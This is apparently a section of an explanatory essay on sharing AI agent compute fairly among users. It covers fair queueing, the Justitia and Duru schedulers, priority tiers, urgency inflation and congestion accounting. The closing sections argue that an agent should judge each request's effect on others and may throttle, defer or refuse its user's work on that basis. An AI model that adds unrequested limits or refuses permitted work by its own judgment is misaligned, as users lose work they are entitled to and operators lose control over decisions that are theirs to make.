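Tokens also differ in how long they take to generate. When Lee and colleagues increased the length of the conversations in a batch from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens, two of the three models took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long to generate each token. A model generates one token for every conversation in the batch before it generates the next, so long conversations slow down the short ones. In a test that mixed prompts of 16,000 and 176,000 tokens, agents with the short prompts fell 19 to 24% further behind their fair share than agents with the long ones.

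Switching between agents can also waste work, because the model may have to reread an agent's stored text if the scheduler removed it from memory to give another agent a turn. Keeping the text in memory avoids this but can keep new agents from getting a turn. Lee and colleagues tested a scheduler called Continuum that keeps stored text while an agent waits for a tool. On one set of recorded coding sessions, its total output was up to 3.5 times that of first come, first served. As the number of agents rose, however, the worst-off 1% went from at least 3.5 times behind their fair share to at least 25.5 times behind.

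### Fair finishing times

A person who asks an agent for a report usually cares more about when it will be ready than about how much of the machine the agent has at each moment. Suppose two agents start together, one with an hour of work and the other with three. If they share the machine equally, they finish after two and four hours. If the machine does the short job first, they finish after one and four hours, so the first user gets the report an hour sooner without delaying the second.

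*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler built on this observation. It aims for *finish-time fairness*, which compares an agent's completion time on the shared machine with the time it would need running alone on an equal share of that machine. The scheduler calculates the order in which agents would finish under ideal equal sharing, then serves them in that order, giving each as much of the machine as it can use. In a small trial with two agents that merged documents, this cut the average completion time from 210 to 166 seconds without delaying either agent.

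The method adapts the finishing numbers of fair queueing. A virtual clock advances at the rate each agent would be served if all active agents shared equally, so it slows down when more agents are active. An agent's finishing number is the virtual time when it arrives plus the amount of service it is predicted to need. Later arrivals slow the clock for everyone equally, so the number never needs revising.

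Yang and colleagues measure cost by how much memory a model call occupies and for how long. For a call with p input tokens and d output tokens,

cost = pd + d² ÷ 2

A call that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 counts as 10.5 million units, seven times the 1.5 million for a call that reads 1,000 and writes 1,000. If output tokens counted double, as in Yang and colleagues' version of the Virtual Token Counter, the longer call would count for only four times as much. Using that simpler measure in Justitia lengthened completion times by up to 42.3%.

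In a test with 300 agents, most of them small, Justitia shortened the average completion time by 57.5% compared with the Virtual Token Counter. 92% of the agents finished no later than under the Counter, and the worst delay was 26%. Always serving the agent with the least remaining work was about as fast on average, but it could starve a large agent while small ones kept arriving. Justitia prevented this because the finishing numbers of new arrivals keep rising and eventually exceed the large agent's number.

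Yang and colleagues proved that no agent finishes more than a fixed amount of time later than it would under ideal equal sharing. That amount is roughly the time the largest agent would need with the whole machine, plus twice the length of the longest model call. With the archive job in the system, the first part alone is three hours. The limit protects a large job from endless postponement, but it guarantees little for a short request.

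Justitia also has to predict how much each agent will use. It does this from the request, using a small neural network trained on 100 earlier runs of the same type of agent. Its predictions were off by 53% on average, but even when Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the true usage by random factors of up to three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5%. Their agents did well-defined jobs, such as summarizing a file or checking facts. Coding agents are harder to predict. Bai and colleagues found that token use differed by up to a factor of thirty between runs of the same problem.

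### Measuring how far an agent has fallen behind

Lee and colleagues built a scheduler called Duru that doesn't need such a forecast. It estimates how far each agent has already fallen behind its fair share and serves the agent furthest behind.

Ordinary slowdown, the measure from the archive example, doesn't show whether an agent has been treated unfairly, because everyone is slow on an overloaded machine. Lee and colleagues therefore use *normalized slowdown*:

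normalized slowdown = service the agent was entitled to ÷ work it has completed

Normalized slowdown is the service an agent was entitled to divided by the service it needed, both measured in minutes of running alone. Suppose four agents share one machine, so each is entitled to a quarter of it. One needs ten minutes of model time and finishes after an hour of waiting and running, not counting time spent on tools. Its ordinary slowdown is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. In that hour it was entitled to fifteen minutes of service, so its normalized slowdown is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. If it had finished after forty minutes, its normalized slowdown would have been 1, meaning it got exactly its fair share. A figure below 1 means it got more.

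Duru updates this figure while the agent runs, using response times measured beforehand on an otherwise idle machine. If there is no memory for a waiting agent whose figure has reached 1, Duru starts it anyway and later pauses other agents that are busy with tools. Starting agents too readily would waste time, because the model would lose stored text and have to process it again.

Tests of Duru covered 15 combinations of models, processors and recorded agent sessions, including sessions from GitHub Copilot. The main measure was the 99th percentile of normalized slowdown, the level that only the worst-treated 1% of agents exceed. Duru lowered it by an average of 44.4% compared with a version of Nvidia's serving system that limits how many agents run at once. Throughput, the total amount of work done, ranged from 8.2% below that baseline to 27.4% above it.

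Fairness got worse in one combination, where the sessions contained long inputs. Reading them slowed the answers the model was writing for others at the same time. Duru can change who waits, but it can't remove this interference between requests that are already running.

Adding fairness can also reduce the amount of hardware needed. In a simulation of 48 hours of Copilot traffic, 97.4% of sessions under Duru finished within five times the time they would have needed alone, compared with 93.4% under Nvidia's system. Duru used an average of 76 processors, while Nvidia's system used 89. Lee and colleagues didn't compare Duru with Justitia, but Duru has an advantage for open-ended work because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

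### The archive job under equal shares

On an ordinary morning, the nineteen colleagues each want 30,000 tokens an hour. This is below the equal share of 50,000, so they get all of it. The archive job gets the remaining 430,000 tokens an hour and finishes in about seven hours, at four in the afternoon. Its slowdown is 2.3, compared with 20 under the fixed cap, and the colleagues wait only for model calls already in progress.

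In a busy hour, each colleague wants 60,000 tokens. Everyone now wants more than the equal share, so all twenty users, including the person with the archive, get 50,000. Stopping the archive job would give each colleague only about 2,600 more. If it stayed this busy from nine to five and everyone's unfinished work carried over, the archive job and the backlog would both be done shortly after 9 p.m. That is about two days before the archive job would have finished under the cap.

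An agent rarely has to refuse anything under this rule, because the scheduler slows large jobs automatically. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a proposal for designing computer systems around language models, argues that an agent should consume no more than its fair share and that the system must enforce this. The agent can't enforce it alone, because it doesn't normally have information about other people's queued jobs. But it can tell the user that the archive will probably take until four, revise the estimate when the office gets busy, and offer to read the most important folders first. If the user needs the result by noon, the agent should say early on that an equal share won't be enough.

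Equal sharing doesn't keep usage within a monthly token budget, so an operator who pays by the token also needs a spending cap. A workplace's scheduler can't protect an outside website either. It can divide the agents' visits fairly among the staff, but only the website's owner can divide the site's capacity among all its visitors.

### Equal shares and unequal needs

The max-min rule assumes that all users have equal rights to the resource, as Demers and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with a capacity of 100, the user who wants 10 gets all of it, while the user who wants 90 gets only 44% of their request. Few people would call this fair if the larger request were for a hospital's staffing plan and the smaller ones were for holiday itineraries.

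Weights can correct for differences known in advance. Kay and Lauder's department gave first-year students half as many shares as second-years because it expected less work from them. Such weights reflect a judgement about people or groups, but the same person may have an urgent request in the morning and a trivial one in the afternoon. Demers and colleagues thought a network should ideally give more to senders who deserve more, but saw no adequate way to identify them.

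Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SAGA*, try to measure need directly. They argue that a customer whose agents take ten steps shouldn't have the same priority as one whose agents take a hundred if both have deadlines to meet. Their scheduler adds up the following for all of a customer's tasks and divides capacity in proportion to the totals:

urgency = remaining work ÷ time until the deadline

If one colleague has 400,000 tokens of work left and another has 60,000, and both have two hours, their urgencies are 200,000 and 30,000 tokens an hour, so the first gets 87% of their shared capacity. In a test with ten simulated customers competing for 64 processors, 99.2% of tasks met their deadlines, but maximum throughput was about 30% lower than with a scheduler designed to process as much as possible.

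This result may not apply to a workplace. Guo and colleagues set the deadlines themselves, at one and a half times the expected duration, so nobody could gain by inventing an earlier one. At work, someone who claims to need the archive by noon would get a larger share than someone who honestly says Friday. The formal guarantee also requires total demand to be within capacity, so it wouldn't hold in the busy hour.

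Equal shares are a reasonable default when the operator has no trustworthy information about need, because nobody loses their share to someone who is merely more insistent. But they make no allowance for the one request in twenty that shouldn't wait, so an operator who wants to make exceptions has to decide who may grant them.

### Who or what gets a share

Whether equal shares are fair depends on what counts as one claimant. Demers and colleagues wrote of networks that "it is not clear what constitutes a user." If each sending computer gets one share, a file server that works for many people gets too little. If each process gets one, people start more processes to get more shares. Demers and colleagues chose to give a share to each pair of sender and receiver, which lets a malicious sender take more by sending to many receivers.

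With agents, the operator must also decide who or what gets an equal share, and that decision can matter more than the choice of scheduler. Suppose the archive job runs as thirty agents in the busy hour, while each of the owner's nineteen colleagues uses one. The operator could give equal shares to users, to agents, or to two teams, one made up of the archive's owner and three colleagues and the other of the remaining sixteen.

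| Unit that gets an equal share | Archive job, tokens an hour | Colleagues, tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50,000 | 50,000 each |
| Agent | about 612,000 | about 20,400 each |
| Team | 320,000 | 60,000 for each of the three teammates, 31,250 for each of the other sixteen |

If the scheduler gave each of the 49 agents an equal share, the archive job would still take most of the capacity. This would happen on an ordinary morning too, because each agent's share would be 20,400 tokens, less than the 30,000 that each colleague then wants. Each additional helper would increase the job's share, so users would have a reason to start as many as possible.

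Kay and Lauder dealt with this by penalizing each process in proportion to the number its owner was running. Duru similarly gives one share to the agent that started a task and divides it among all the agents working on that task, so thirty agents together get no more than one share. But a user who starts thirty separate tasks still gets thirty shares. Justitia also treats each agent as a separate claimant, so someone could move ahead in the queue by splitting a large job into several small ones. To prevent this, an operator has to add up everything each person is running.

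Sharing by team makes sense when teams have paid for the capacity, or when one team's deadline shouldn't slow down the rest. On Kay and Lauder's machine, if each class had had its own share, the rush before an assignment would have slowed down only the students who had to hand it in. As the table shows, equal shares for teams of different sizes favour people in small teams. The operator can avoid this by weighting each team's share by its number of members. Everyone in the busy hour would then get 50,000 again, and if someone was away, their teammates would have first claim on their unused share.

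A shared assistant such as Claude Tag has the same problem as the file server. If the assistant counts as one user, everyone who writes to it has to split a single share, while people with private sessions each get a whole one. The scheduler should count each request against the share of the person who made it.

An employer usually does best to divide resources equally by person, counting all of that person's sessions and helpers together. On a public service, people can open extra accounts to get more than an equal share, just as they can to get around caps.

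## Priority for more urgent work

An assistant that divides its capacity equally between jobs can finish urgent work too late to be useful. Suppose two colleagues each ask for a job that would take the assistant's full capacity for an hour. One needs a summary for a ten o'clock hearing, and the other wants a folder sorted by the end of the day. If both jobs start at nine and share the assistant equally, both finish at eleven, an hour after the hearing began. If the assistant does the summary first, it finishes the summary at ten and the folder is still ready at eleven.

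An hour's delay ruins some work and makes no difference to other work, so treating the two alike wastes value. A system can avoid this by sorting requests into *priority classes* and serving some classes before others. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, lists "treating every agent as equally important" as a common mistake, because a surge of background work can then slow down the agents that people are waiting for.

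### Strict priority and starvation

Under *strict priority*, the system serves a lower class of requests only when nothing from a higher class is waiting. Suppose the workplace puts the archive job in a low class and all other requests in a normal one. On an ordinary morning, the archive job finishes in about seven hours, as it would under equal shares. In a busy hour, colleagues' requests alone exceed what the assistant can process, so the archive job gets nothing. If every hour were like that, it would never finish. Engineers call this indefinite postponement *starvation*.

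Giving urgent work priority does more harm to low-priority jobs if demand never falls. If the office is busy from nine to five and then closes, the assistant clears the colleagues' backlog shortly after six and completes the archive shortly after nine, the same time as under equal shares. The colleagues finish about half an hour sooner than they would under equal shares, and the archive's owner loses only the partial results they would have had during the day. A public service with users in every time zone may never have a quiet period, so a low-priority job could wait for days.

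*Ageing* counters starvation by raising a request's rank as it waits. On a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US research centre, jobs gain priority while they queue, up to a maximum. Waiting time is one of five factors that determine a job's rank and has a nominal weight of 4%, so even a long wait can't raise the rank much.

Ageing can also let a large job block newer requests. Suppose normal requests start with 100 points, the archive's requests start with none, and every waiting request gains 20 points an hour. Since all of them gain at the same rate, the archive's requests are treated as if they had arrived five hours later than they did. They all entered the queue at nine, so they rank behind everything the colleagues sent before two o'clock. On a busy day, the assistant finishes those earlier requests at about 2:40. It then works only on the archive's requests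 for three hours, and anyone who wrote after two gets nothing until about 5:40. To prevent this, the operator can limit the job to a few queued requests at a time, so that each new one starts from zero, or limit how much capacity aged requests may take.

### Weights and reserved capacity

*Weighted priority* guarantees each class a fraction of the capacity:

minimum rate of a class = capacity × its weight ÷ the sum of all weights

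Classes can use any capacity that other classes leave free. With weights of 39 for normal requests and 1 for the archive, the archive job gets 25,000 tokens in a busy hour, half an equal share. With weights of 9 and 1, it gets 100,000, while the nineteen colleagues get about 47,000 each. The archive job then gets more than each colleague despite its lower priority, because only one person is using that class.

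*Learnings from Deploying Network QoS Alignment to Application Priorities for Storage Services* (Buckley, Pazhooheshy et al., 2025) reports that traffic inside Google's data centres sometimes moved faster after a switch to a class with a lower weight, because the top class was carrying too much traffic. A sender who contributes little to the total load should choose, roughly, the class with the higher weight per unit of load.

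*Reserved capacity* stays available to its holder even when the holder isn't using it. If the workplace reserved 100,000 tokens an hour for emergencies, an urgent request could start without waiting for the archive job. But on an ordinary morning the archive job would have 330,000 tokens an hour instead of 430,000 and would take nine hours instead of seven. Such a reservation isn't work-conserving, so it is worthwhile only where a short delay would do serious damage.

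### The tiers that AI providers sell

Google added two tiers to its Gemini service in April 2026. In *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, Loher and Harrirou (2026) explained that developers of agents have to manage high-volume background tasks separately from interactive ones. Lee and colleagues found six tiers across the industry, from processors that serve a single customer to discounted bulk jobs. The table shows five. The reserved tier is Amazon's (AWS, *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*), and the others are Google's (Google, *Priority inference* and *Flex inference*).

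| Tier | Price | Time to answer | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Fixed rate for each 1,000 tokens a minute of capacity | No stated time; 99.5% uptime target | Flexibility: a commitment of one or three months, used or not |
| Priority | 75–100% above standard | Seconds | Money |
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes | A place ahead of others at busy times |
| Flex | Half of standard | Target of 1–15 minutes | Certainty: Google may drop requests when standard traffic surges |
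| Batch | Half of standard | Up to 24 hours | Immediate answers to build the next step on |

Reserved capacity is sold in amounts too large for small customers. Amazon's minimum is 100,000 input tokens a minute, or 6,000,000 an hour, which is six times what the workplace's assistant can process in total.

Even priority tiers have limits. Google caps priority requests at 0.3 times the standard rate limit and handles any excess as standard traffic, at the standard price. OpenAI's priority tier, renamed in July 2026, costs twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Fast mode*. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says the company may move some requests to standard processing if the service has slowed down and the customer's traffic is growing too quickly. It also advises against using the tier for large data jobs, which often don't need the speed. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes priority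 as a legacy product. The company no longer sells new commitments, and existing ones don't cover recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

The cheaper tiers cost the same, but batch can be much slower for an agent whose steps each depend on the one before. Forty such steps would take between forty minutes and ten hours in the flex tier if it met its target, while each step could take a day in the batch tier. The archive job could still run overnight as a batch at half price, because the assistant can index most of the documents independently of each other.

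Flex requests can go unserved if higher-priority work keeps arriving. At busy times Amazon processes them after standard requests, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock service tiers*, and AWS's *Capacity and Performance* lists no service-level agreement for the flex tier. OpenAI occasionally refuses flex requests and doesn't charge for those it refuses, according to its *Flex processing*.

An agent that receives such a refusal can wait or pay more. Google doesn't move a flex request to the standard tier automatically, because the customer might not expect the charge, but its sample program makes the switch after three failed attempts. OpenAI suggests the same fallback for work that is worth the extra cost. An agent that switches by default adds to standard traffic when the provider is short of capacity. An agent should switch only if the user needs the result soon and has accepted the higher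 price. Otherwise, it should keep retrying at growing intervals.

### How a token pool admits a request

Cunningham's token pools combine several of these methods in one admission rule. Each customer belongs to a class with a weight:

| Class | Weight | Treatment when capacity is short |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 1,000 | Keeps its baseline, even when idle |
| Guaranteed | 1,000 | Keeps its baseline but can never exceed it |
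| Elastic | 100 | May fall below its baseline and gets compensation later |
| Spot | 1 | Gets only what others leave over |
| Preemptible | 0.1 | The system may stop its requests midway |

The system checks each new request in this order:

1. The customer's entitlement must be active.
2. If the request sets no maximum length for the answer, the system assumes a default.
3. The customer must have fewer requests running than its limit allows.
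4. The input plus the longest permitted answer must fit in what remains of the customer's token allowance.
5. If the pool is full, the request's priority must exceed a threshold, which is the lowest priority among the requests already admitted.

The system rejects a request that fails the last check and states how long to wait before trying again. With Cunningham's typical settings, the priority is

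priority = class weight × (1 + 4 × debt) ÷ [(1 + 2 × T) × (1 + burst score)]

T is the response time the customer needs divided by the pool's average, so a customer who needs faster answers ranks higher. The burst score, as before, penalizes prolonged use above the baseline. Debt is ageing applied to a customer rather than to a single request. It is a moving average of the shortfall, (baseline − service received) ÷ baseline.

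Cunningham tested the rule with a simulated outage that cut capacity from 16 simultaneous requests to 8. Two elastic customers each had a baseline of five requests: a coding assistant that needed answers within half a second and a data pipeline that could wait 30 seconds. The assistant's priority started at 93.8 and the pipeline's at 20.3. The system rejected 317 of the pipeline's requests and none of the assistant's for low priority. As the pipeline's debt grew to 0.775, its priority rose to 83. But the assistant had also built up debt, so the ratio between their priorities only fell from 4.6 to 3.9.

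Debt therefore narrowed the differences in priority without changing the ranking. A customer who receives nothing has a shortfall of 1, so debt can at most multiply a priority by five, which isn't enough to raise an elastic customer above a guaranteed one with the same required response time, whose weight is ten times as high. Spot customers accumulate no debt. In another of Cunningham's tests, a spot customer's share fell to almost nothing when a second guaranteed customer arrived, and recovered only when that customer left. An operator who wants the archive job to make some progress every day should put it in the elastic class.

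Both tests ran on a single server with requests of at most a few hundred tokens. They show that the rule puts customers in the intended order, but an agent's long conversations occupy memory for much longer than these requests did and could make the system slower to react.

### Ranking requests under another company's limit

An operator often has to divide capacity it doesn't control, such as a provider's limit on requests and tokens for the whole organisation. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) presents Backpressure, a program for this situation. It works with software that runs multi-step tasks for many customers in a fixed number of slots. Normally, a task that hits the provider's limit keeps its slot while it waits to retry, so one busy customer can fill all the slots with waiting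 tasks.

Backpressure checks every call before it leaves the operator's system. The call has to fit within the provider's limits, its priority class's share of those limits, and its customer's fair share of that class. If it fails any check, the program sets a timer to retry the call and frees the slot. A class can borrow capacity that another leaves idle. Kosorin and colleagues decided against strict priority because one customer with a constant stream of top-class requests could use up the provider's whole limit and leave nothing for the lower classes.

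Backpressure was tested against a simulated provider that accepted 60 requests a second. Six customers were divided into three classes, entitled to 50%, 30% and 20% of the capacity, and the lowest class ran four times as many tasks as the highest. With ordinary retries, the lowest class got about four times as much service as the highest. With Backpressure, the classes got 21.3, 18.5 and 11.8 requests a second, in the intended order. The top class's 95th-percentile response time fell from 3.5 to 0.4 seconds. The provider rejected 4.1% of calls, down from 23.2%, but total throughput was about 10% lower.

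Fairness rose from 0.60 to 0.89 on an index that equals 1 when every customer gets the same fraction of their entitlement. It still reached 0.84 when Kosorin and colleagues switched off the priority classes that put the most urgent work first, so most of the improvement came from sharing between customers.

Counting tokens also mattered when long prompts made tokens the scarce resource. The three other systems in the test then served each class at roughly 10 requests a second, while Backpressure still served them in order of priority, at 14.3, 8.8 and 5.9. Backpressure depends on the operator knowing the provider's exact limits and on no other traffic counting against them, so a colleague's script that calls the provider directly would undermine it.

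### When everyone says their work is urgent

A priority ranking is only as accurate as the information it uses. If marking a request urgent has no downside for users, they will do it too often, and their agents can do it on every call. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, if a user tells an agent to finish as soon as possible, it may mark all forty of its steps as top priority.

*Aequitas* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem inside Google. Applications there sort their network requests into performance-critical, non-critical and best-effort, the last of which includes work such as backups. Before the company changed its system, 54.5% of best-effort requests travelled in a higher network class than they needed. When an overload made an application miss its targets, its developers could ask for a higher class and often got it, which Zhang and colleagues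 call a "race to the top". Buckley and colleagues point out that if everyone ends up in the top class, the classes no longer separate urgent work from the rest.

Exaggeration doesn't explain all of these errors. Operators commonly gave all of an application's traffic the same class, so a critical application's backups also got the top class. In addition, 17.3% of the performance-critical requests were in too low a class, which would not have helped their developers.

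One remedy is a priority budget, which lets people decide what is urgent but limits how often they can claim priority. Mistral's *Priority Tier* accepts requests only up to a limit set for each customer. If the workplace gave each of its twenty staff 20,000 priority tokens a day, together they could claim at most 400,000. Even if everyone used their full budget at once, the assistant would clear the priority queue in 24 minutes. Nobody has to check whether a deadline is real, because anyone who invents one has fewer priority tokens left for urgent work later.

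Charging more for priority has a similar effect. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* sets out the rules at a US government supercomputing centre, where each project has an allocation of computing time. A premium job uses up the allocation at twice the regular rate, or four times once the project has used 20% of its allocation on premium jobs. Users can queue only five premium jobs at a time, compared with 5,000 regular ones.

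Doubling the charge for premium jobs was not enough on its own to limit their use. Verdier (2008), in *discussion of premium usage at NUG teleconference today*, told the centre's users that these jobs had still made up more than a quarter of one machine's use in the past month. Some users proposed a higher charge for projects above a threshold such as 10%, much like the current rule. Charges also deter users from exaggerating urgency only if the users bear them personally. Where an employer pays for the tokens, an urgent request should count double against the user's own allowance.

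The operator can also assign the classes itself. Kubernetes is software that distributes programs across many machines. Its documentation page *Pod Priority and Preemption* warns that a malicious user could claim the highest priority and push out other people's programs, and recommends that administrators use quotas to prevent this. Google now maps each request's declared priority to a network class by a fixed rule. In addition, Aequitas measures delays and, when the targets are at risk, moves excess traffic from the higher classes to the lowest and notifies the application. The slowest 1% of requests improved by an average of 10% across fifty clusters of machines. According to Buckley and colleagues, the hardest part was persuading teams to accept a lower class.

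Operators can't foresee every emergency, but they can often tell whether a person is waiting for an answer, which is a better default basis for priority than a user's own urgency label. They can also base priority on recent use, as the internet provider Comcast did when it lowered the priority of heavy users during congestion. A sensible workplace policy would put interactive requests ahead of background jobs and allow each user a few exceptions.

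The agent then has to classify requests honestly, based on when the user needs the result rather than how forcefully they ask. It should ask for the deadline if the answer would affect the class. For the archive job, it could suggest the background class and mention that a busy day would delay the result until the evening. It shouldn't use the user's priority budget without permission.

### Priority for those who can pay

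When a provider sells priority for money, the order of service depends on wealth as well as urgency. A company that wants slightly faster product descriptions can be served before a person whose benefits appeal is due that afternoon. At NERSC, a project that uses priority has less computing time left for its other work, whereas a rich customer of an AI provider may hardly notice the extra charge.

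Defenders of paid tiers can answer that these tiers also help people who have little money but can wait. At half price, the same budget buys twice as much work. NCAR, the US centre for atmospheric research, similarly charges 70% of the regular rate for its economy class. But these discounts don't help people who have little money and need results quickly.

It is better to guarantee everyone a minimum, which weighted classes can do and strict priority can't. Suppose a public service with a capacity of 1,000,000 tokens an hour guarantees a quarter of it to people who pay nothing. With 100 such users at once, each can count on 2,500 tokens an hour, enough for a short letter, but with 1,000, each can count on only 250. The operator therefore has to set the minimum per person and sell priority only on the capacity left after covering everyone's minimum.

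## Judging each request by its effect on others

A scheduler works with quantities it can count, such as tokens, requests and waiting time. It can take into account why a person wants a job done, or when the result stops being useful, only if someone declares that information. It also can't protect outside services that set no limits of their own, such as the 1,000 restaurant websites an agent might open to book one dinner.

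An agent usually has more information than a scheduler. It can read the request and often the related documents, which may show that a summary is needed for a ten o'clock hearing or that nobody will open an index before next week. It also chooses which websites to visit and which offices to write to. Supporters of impact-based refusal conclude that the agent is often better able than a scheduler to judge how badly a request would affect other people. They can draw on research into network congestion and into agents that learn by trial and error.

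### Counting congestion instead of use

Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, rejects the idea that equal rates are fair. Briscoe, a network researcher at the telephone company BT, argues that people should answer for how much their traffic restricts other people's. Briscoe measures this effect as *congestion volume*:

congestion = (total demand − capacity) ÷ total demand

congestion volume = the user's rate × congestion × time

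Congestion is zero while demand stays within capacity. In Briscoe's example, two users send 200 and 300 kilobits a second for half a second into a line that carries 450 kilobits a second. Demand exceeds capacity by 50 of the 500 kilobits sent each second, so congestion is 10% and the users' congestion volumes are 10 and 15 kilobits.

Suppose the archive job requests 1,000,000 tokens an hour. At midnight it runs alone, and its congestion volume is zero. At nine on an ordinary morning the colleagues request another 570,000, so congestion is 570,000 ÷ 1,570,000, or 36%. In the first hour the archive job's congestion volume is about 363,000 tokens, compared with 11,000 for each colleague. A token allowance would count both runs the same. If the job slowed down to the 430,000 tokens an hour that the colleagues leave free, its congestion volume would again be zero, even though it would use fourteen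 times as much as any colleague.

An operator could therefore give each person a monthly allowance of congestion instead of tokens. Briscoe proposes something similar for internet providers, whose customers prefer a flat fee to unpredictable charges. Dividing a job among thirty helpers would not reduce its congestion volume, which depends only on the tokens requested, but a person who opened a second account would still get a second allowance.

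Briscoe also objects that equal shares ignore past use. Suppose a refugee camp receives one loaf at a time and divides each loaf equally among the people in the queue. If one person is in every queue and everyone else is in only one, that person gets the most bread. A record of past use would show this but not whether the person was greedy or had a greater need, which an agent can at least ask about.

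But Briscoe's theory doesn't support having an agent judge whether a purpose is worthwhile. Briscoe thinks only the congestion users cause for others needs measuring, because benefits are private. Nobody expects a person who loves hot showers to pay more for electricity than a neighbour who uses the same amount to make toast. Briscoe relies on a proof by the mathematician Frank Kelly that, under certain assumptions, users who are held accountable for the congestion they cause will choose rates that maximize everyone's combined benefit. On this view, the agent should work out how much congestion the archive job would cause for the colleagues, and the job's owner should decide whether it is worth that much of their allowance.

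The Network Working Group, a body of internet engineers, replied to Briscoe's criticism of equal rates by arguing that roughly equal rates are an appropriate goal for ordinary traffic, though not the only possible one. A workplace can combine the two approaches by letting a scheduler enforce equal shares while agents use congestion to decide when to start large jobs.

Congestion volume can mislead an agent deciding on a single job, because it spreads the blame across all users. In the busy hour, the colleagues want 1,140,000 tokens. If the archive job adds 50,000, congestion is 16% and the job's congestion volume is only about 8,000 tokens. Yet under equal shares, the job leaves the colleagues with 50,000 fewer tokens in total, and the agent should base its decision on that loss.

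### Agents that weigh other people's prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make the effect on others part of an agent's goal. Their agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent that gets rewards only for its own task has no reason to leave anything for others. Alamdari and colleagues therefore change the reward for the agent's last step:

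final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The state in which the agent leaves the world is s′. V(s′) is the total reward that someone else can expect from then on, given a particular set of aims and abilities. The agent doesn't know other people's aims, so it averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability P(V). The factor γ discounts later rewards. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count, respectively, so an agent with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else.

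For agents that act at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues add a share of the others' expected reward at every step. They tested this version in a small simulated world where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. The table shows their results with α₁ set to 1.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
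|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once 90 × α₂ is greater than 1. It loses 8 points by letting the second agent go first and saves that agent 8, so that is worthwhile only if α₂ is greater than 1.

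Even a little consideration for others is enough reason to avoid a large harm when avoiding it is easy, as it often is with shared capacity. If the archive job takes the whole assistant from nine until noon, nineteen colleagues lose at least three hours each, or 57 in total. Slowing the job down so that nobody else has to wait would take four hours from its owner. If an hour matters equally to everyone, slowing down is better whenever the coefficient of consideration for others is above 4 ÷ 57, or about 0.07.

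The basic formula can also lead an agent to help strangers at its user's expense. In another test, agents with high coefficients carried extra materials to the factory for the next agent. Alamdari and colleagues describe a variant that counts only losses. It replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This variant suits an assistant better, because colleagues can reasonably expect another person's agent to avoid making them worse off, but can't expect it to do their work. A further variant considers only the person who would be worst off, so it would protect the one colleague with a hearing at ten, whose loss could be hard to see in an average.

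Someone has to choose the coefficients, and the choice can harm people. In one example, three agents are heading for an exit and the shortest path crosses a garden, whose owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. When the acting agent gives the owner a coefficient of 1, it walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

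Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved how to estimate realistically what others want, or how to compare rewards that agents measure on different scales. An agent penalized at the end for its effect on others may also have a reason never to finish. A language model doesn't calculate such a sum when it receives a request, so the formula mainly helps an operator decide what the agent should weigh. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) argues that consideration for others' future wellbeing and agency can help AI systems serve people with different values.

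### Estimating the effect of a request

A practical procedure starts with the total use of each shared resource, including visits to websites and letters to officials as well as tokens:

total use = (the agent's own use + its helpers' use) × (1 + the fraction of work it has to repeat)

Testing a small sample first makes the estimate more reliable. Suppose the agent indexes ten of an archive's 600 documents, which takes 48,000 tokens including the helpers' share, or 4,800 each. If it expects to repeat 4% of the work after errors, the total is 600 × 4,800 × 1.04, or about 3,000,000 tokens. Because repeated runs of the same task often differ by a factor of two, the agent should also check what would happen if the job used 6,000,000.

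The agent then compares the rate at which the job would use each resource with the spare capacity, which is the total capacity minus what other people want. If the job's rate x is no higher than the spare capacity s, nobody has to wait for it. If x is higher, the queue grows by x − s every hour. Where a service handles requests in order of arrival, someone who sends a request t hours after the job began has to wait for

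wait = (x − s) × t ÷ capacity

The agent also has to consider how many people would wait and how urgent their work is.

*Slowdown as a metric for congestion control fairness* offers a standard for judging such delays, under which sharing is fair when no transfer "unnecessarily prolongs" another. For agents, a delay to others would count against a job if the job's owner could have avoided causing it without missing a deadline. The paper's experiments also give a reason not to rely on forecasts. Sending short transfers first did not work better than fair queueing, although in theory it should have, because internet connections start slowly and a short transfer spends most of its time in that phase. An agent should therefore compare its estimate with actual waiting times once a job is running.

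### The mildest sufficient response

Several responses may keep the harm to others acceptable, and the agent should choose the one that costs its user least. They usually rank as follows, from mildest to most severe:

1. Proceed with the request as it stands.
2. Shrink the job, for example by reusing earlier search results or reading three restaurant websites instead of 1,000.
3. Throttle it to the rate that other people leave free.
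4. Defer it, for example until the following night.
5. Ask the user or the operator, if every remaining option would make somebody miss something important or if the estimate is too uncertain.
6. Refuse, if the harm would be unacceptable however slowly or late the agent did the job.

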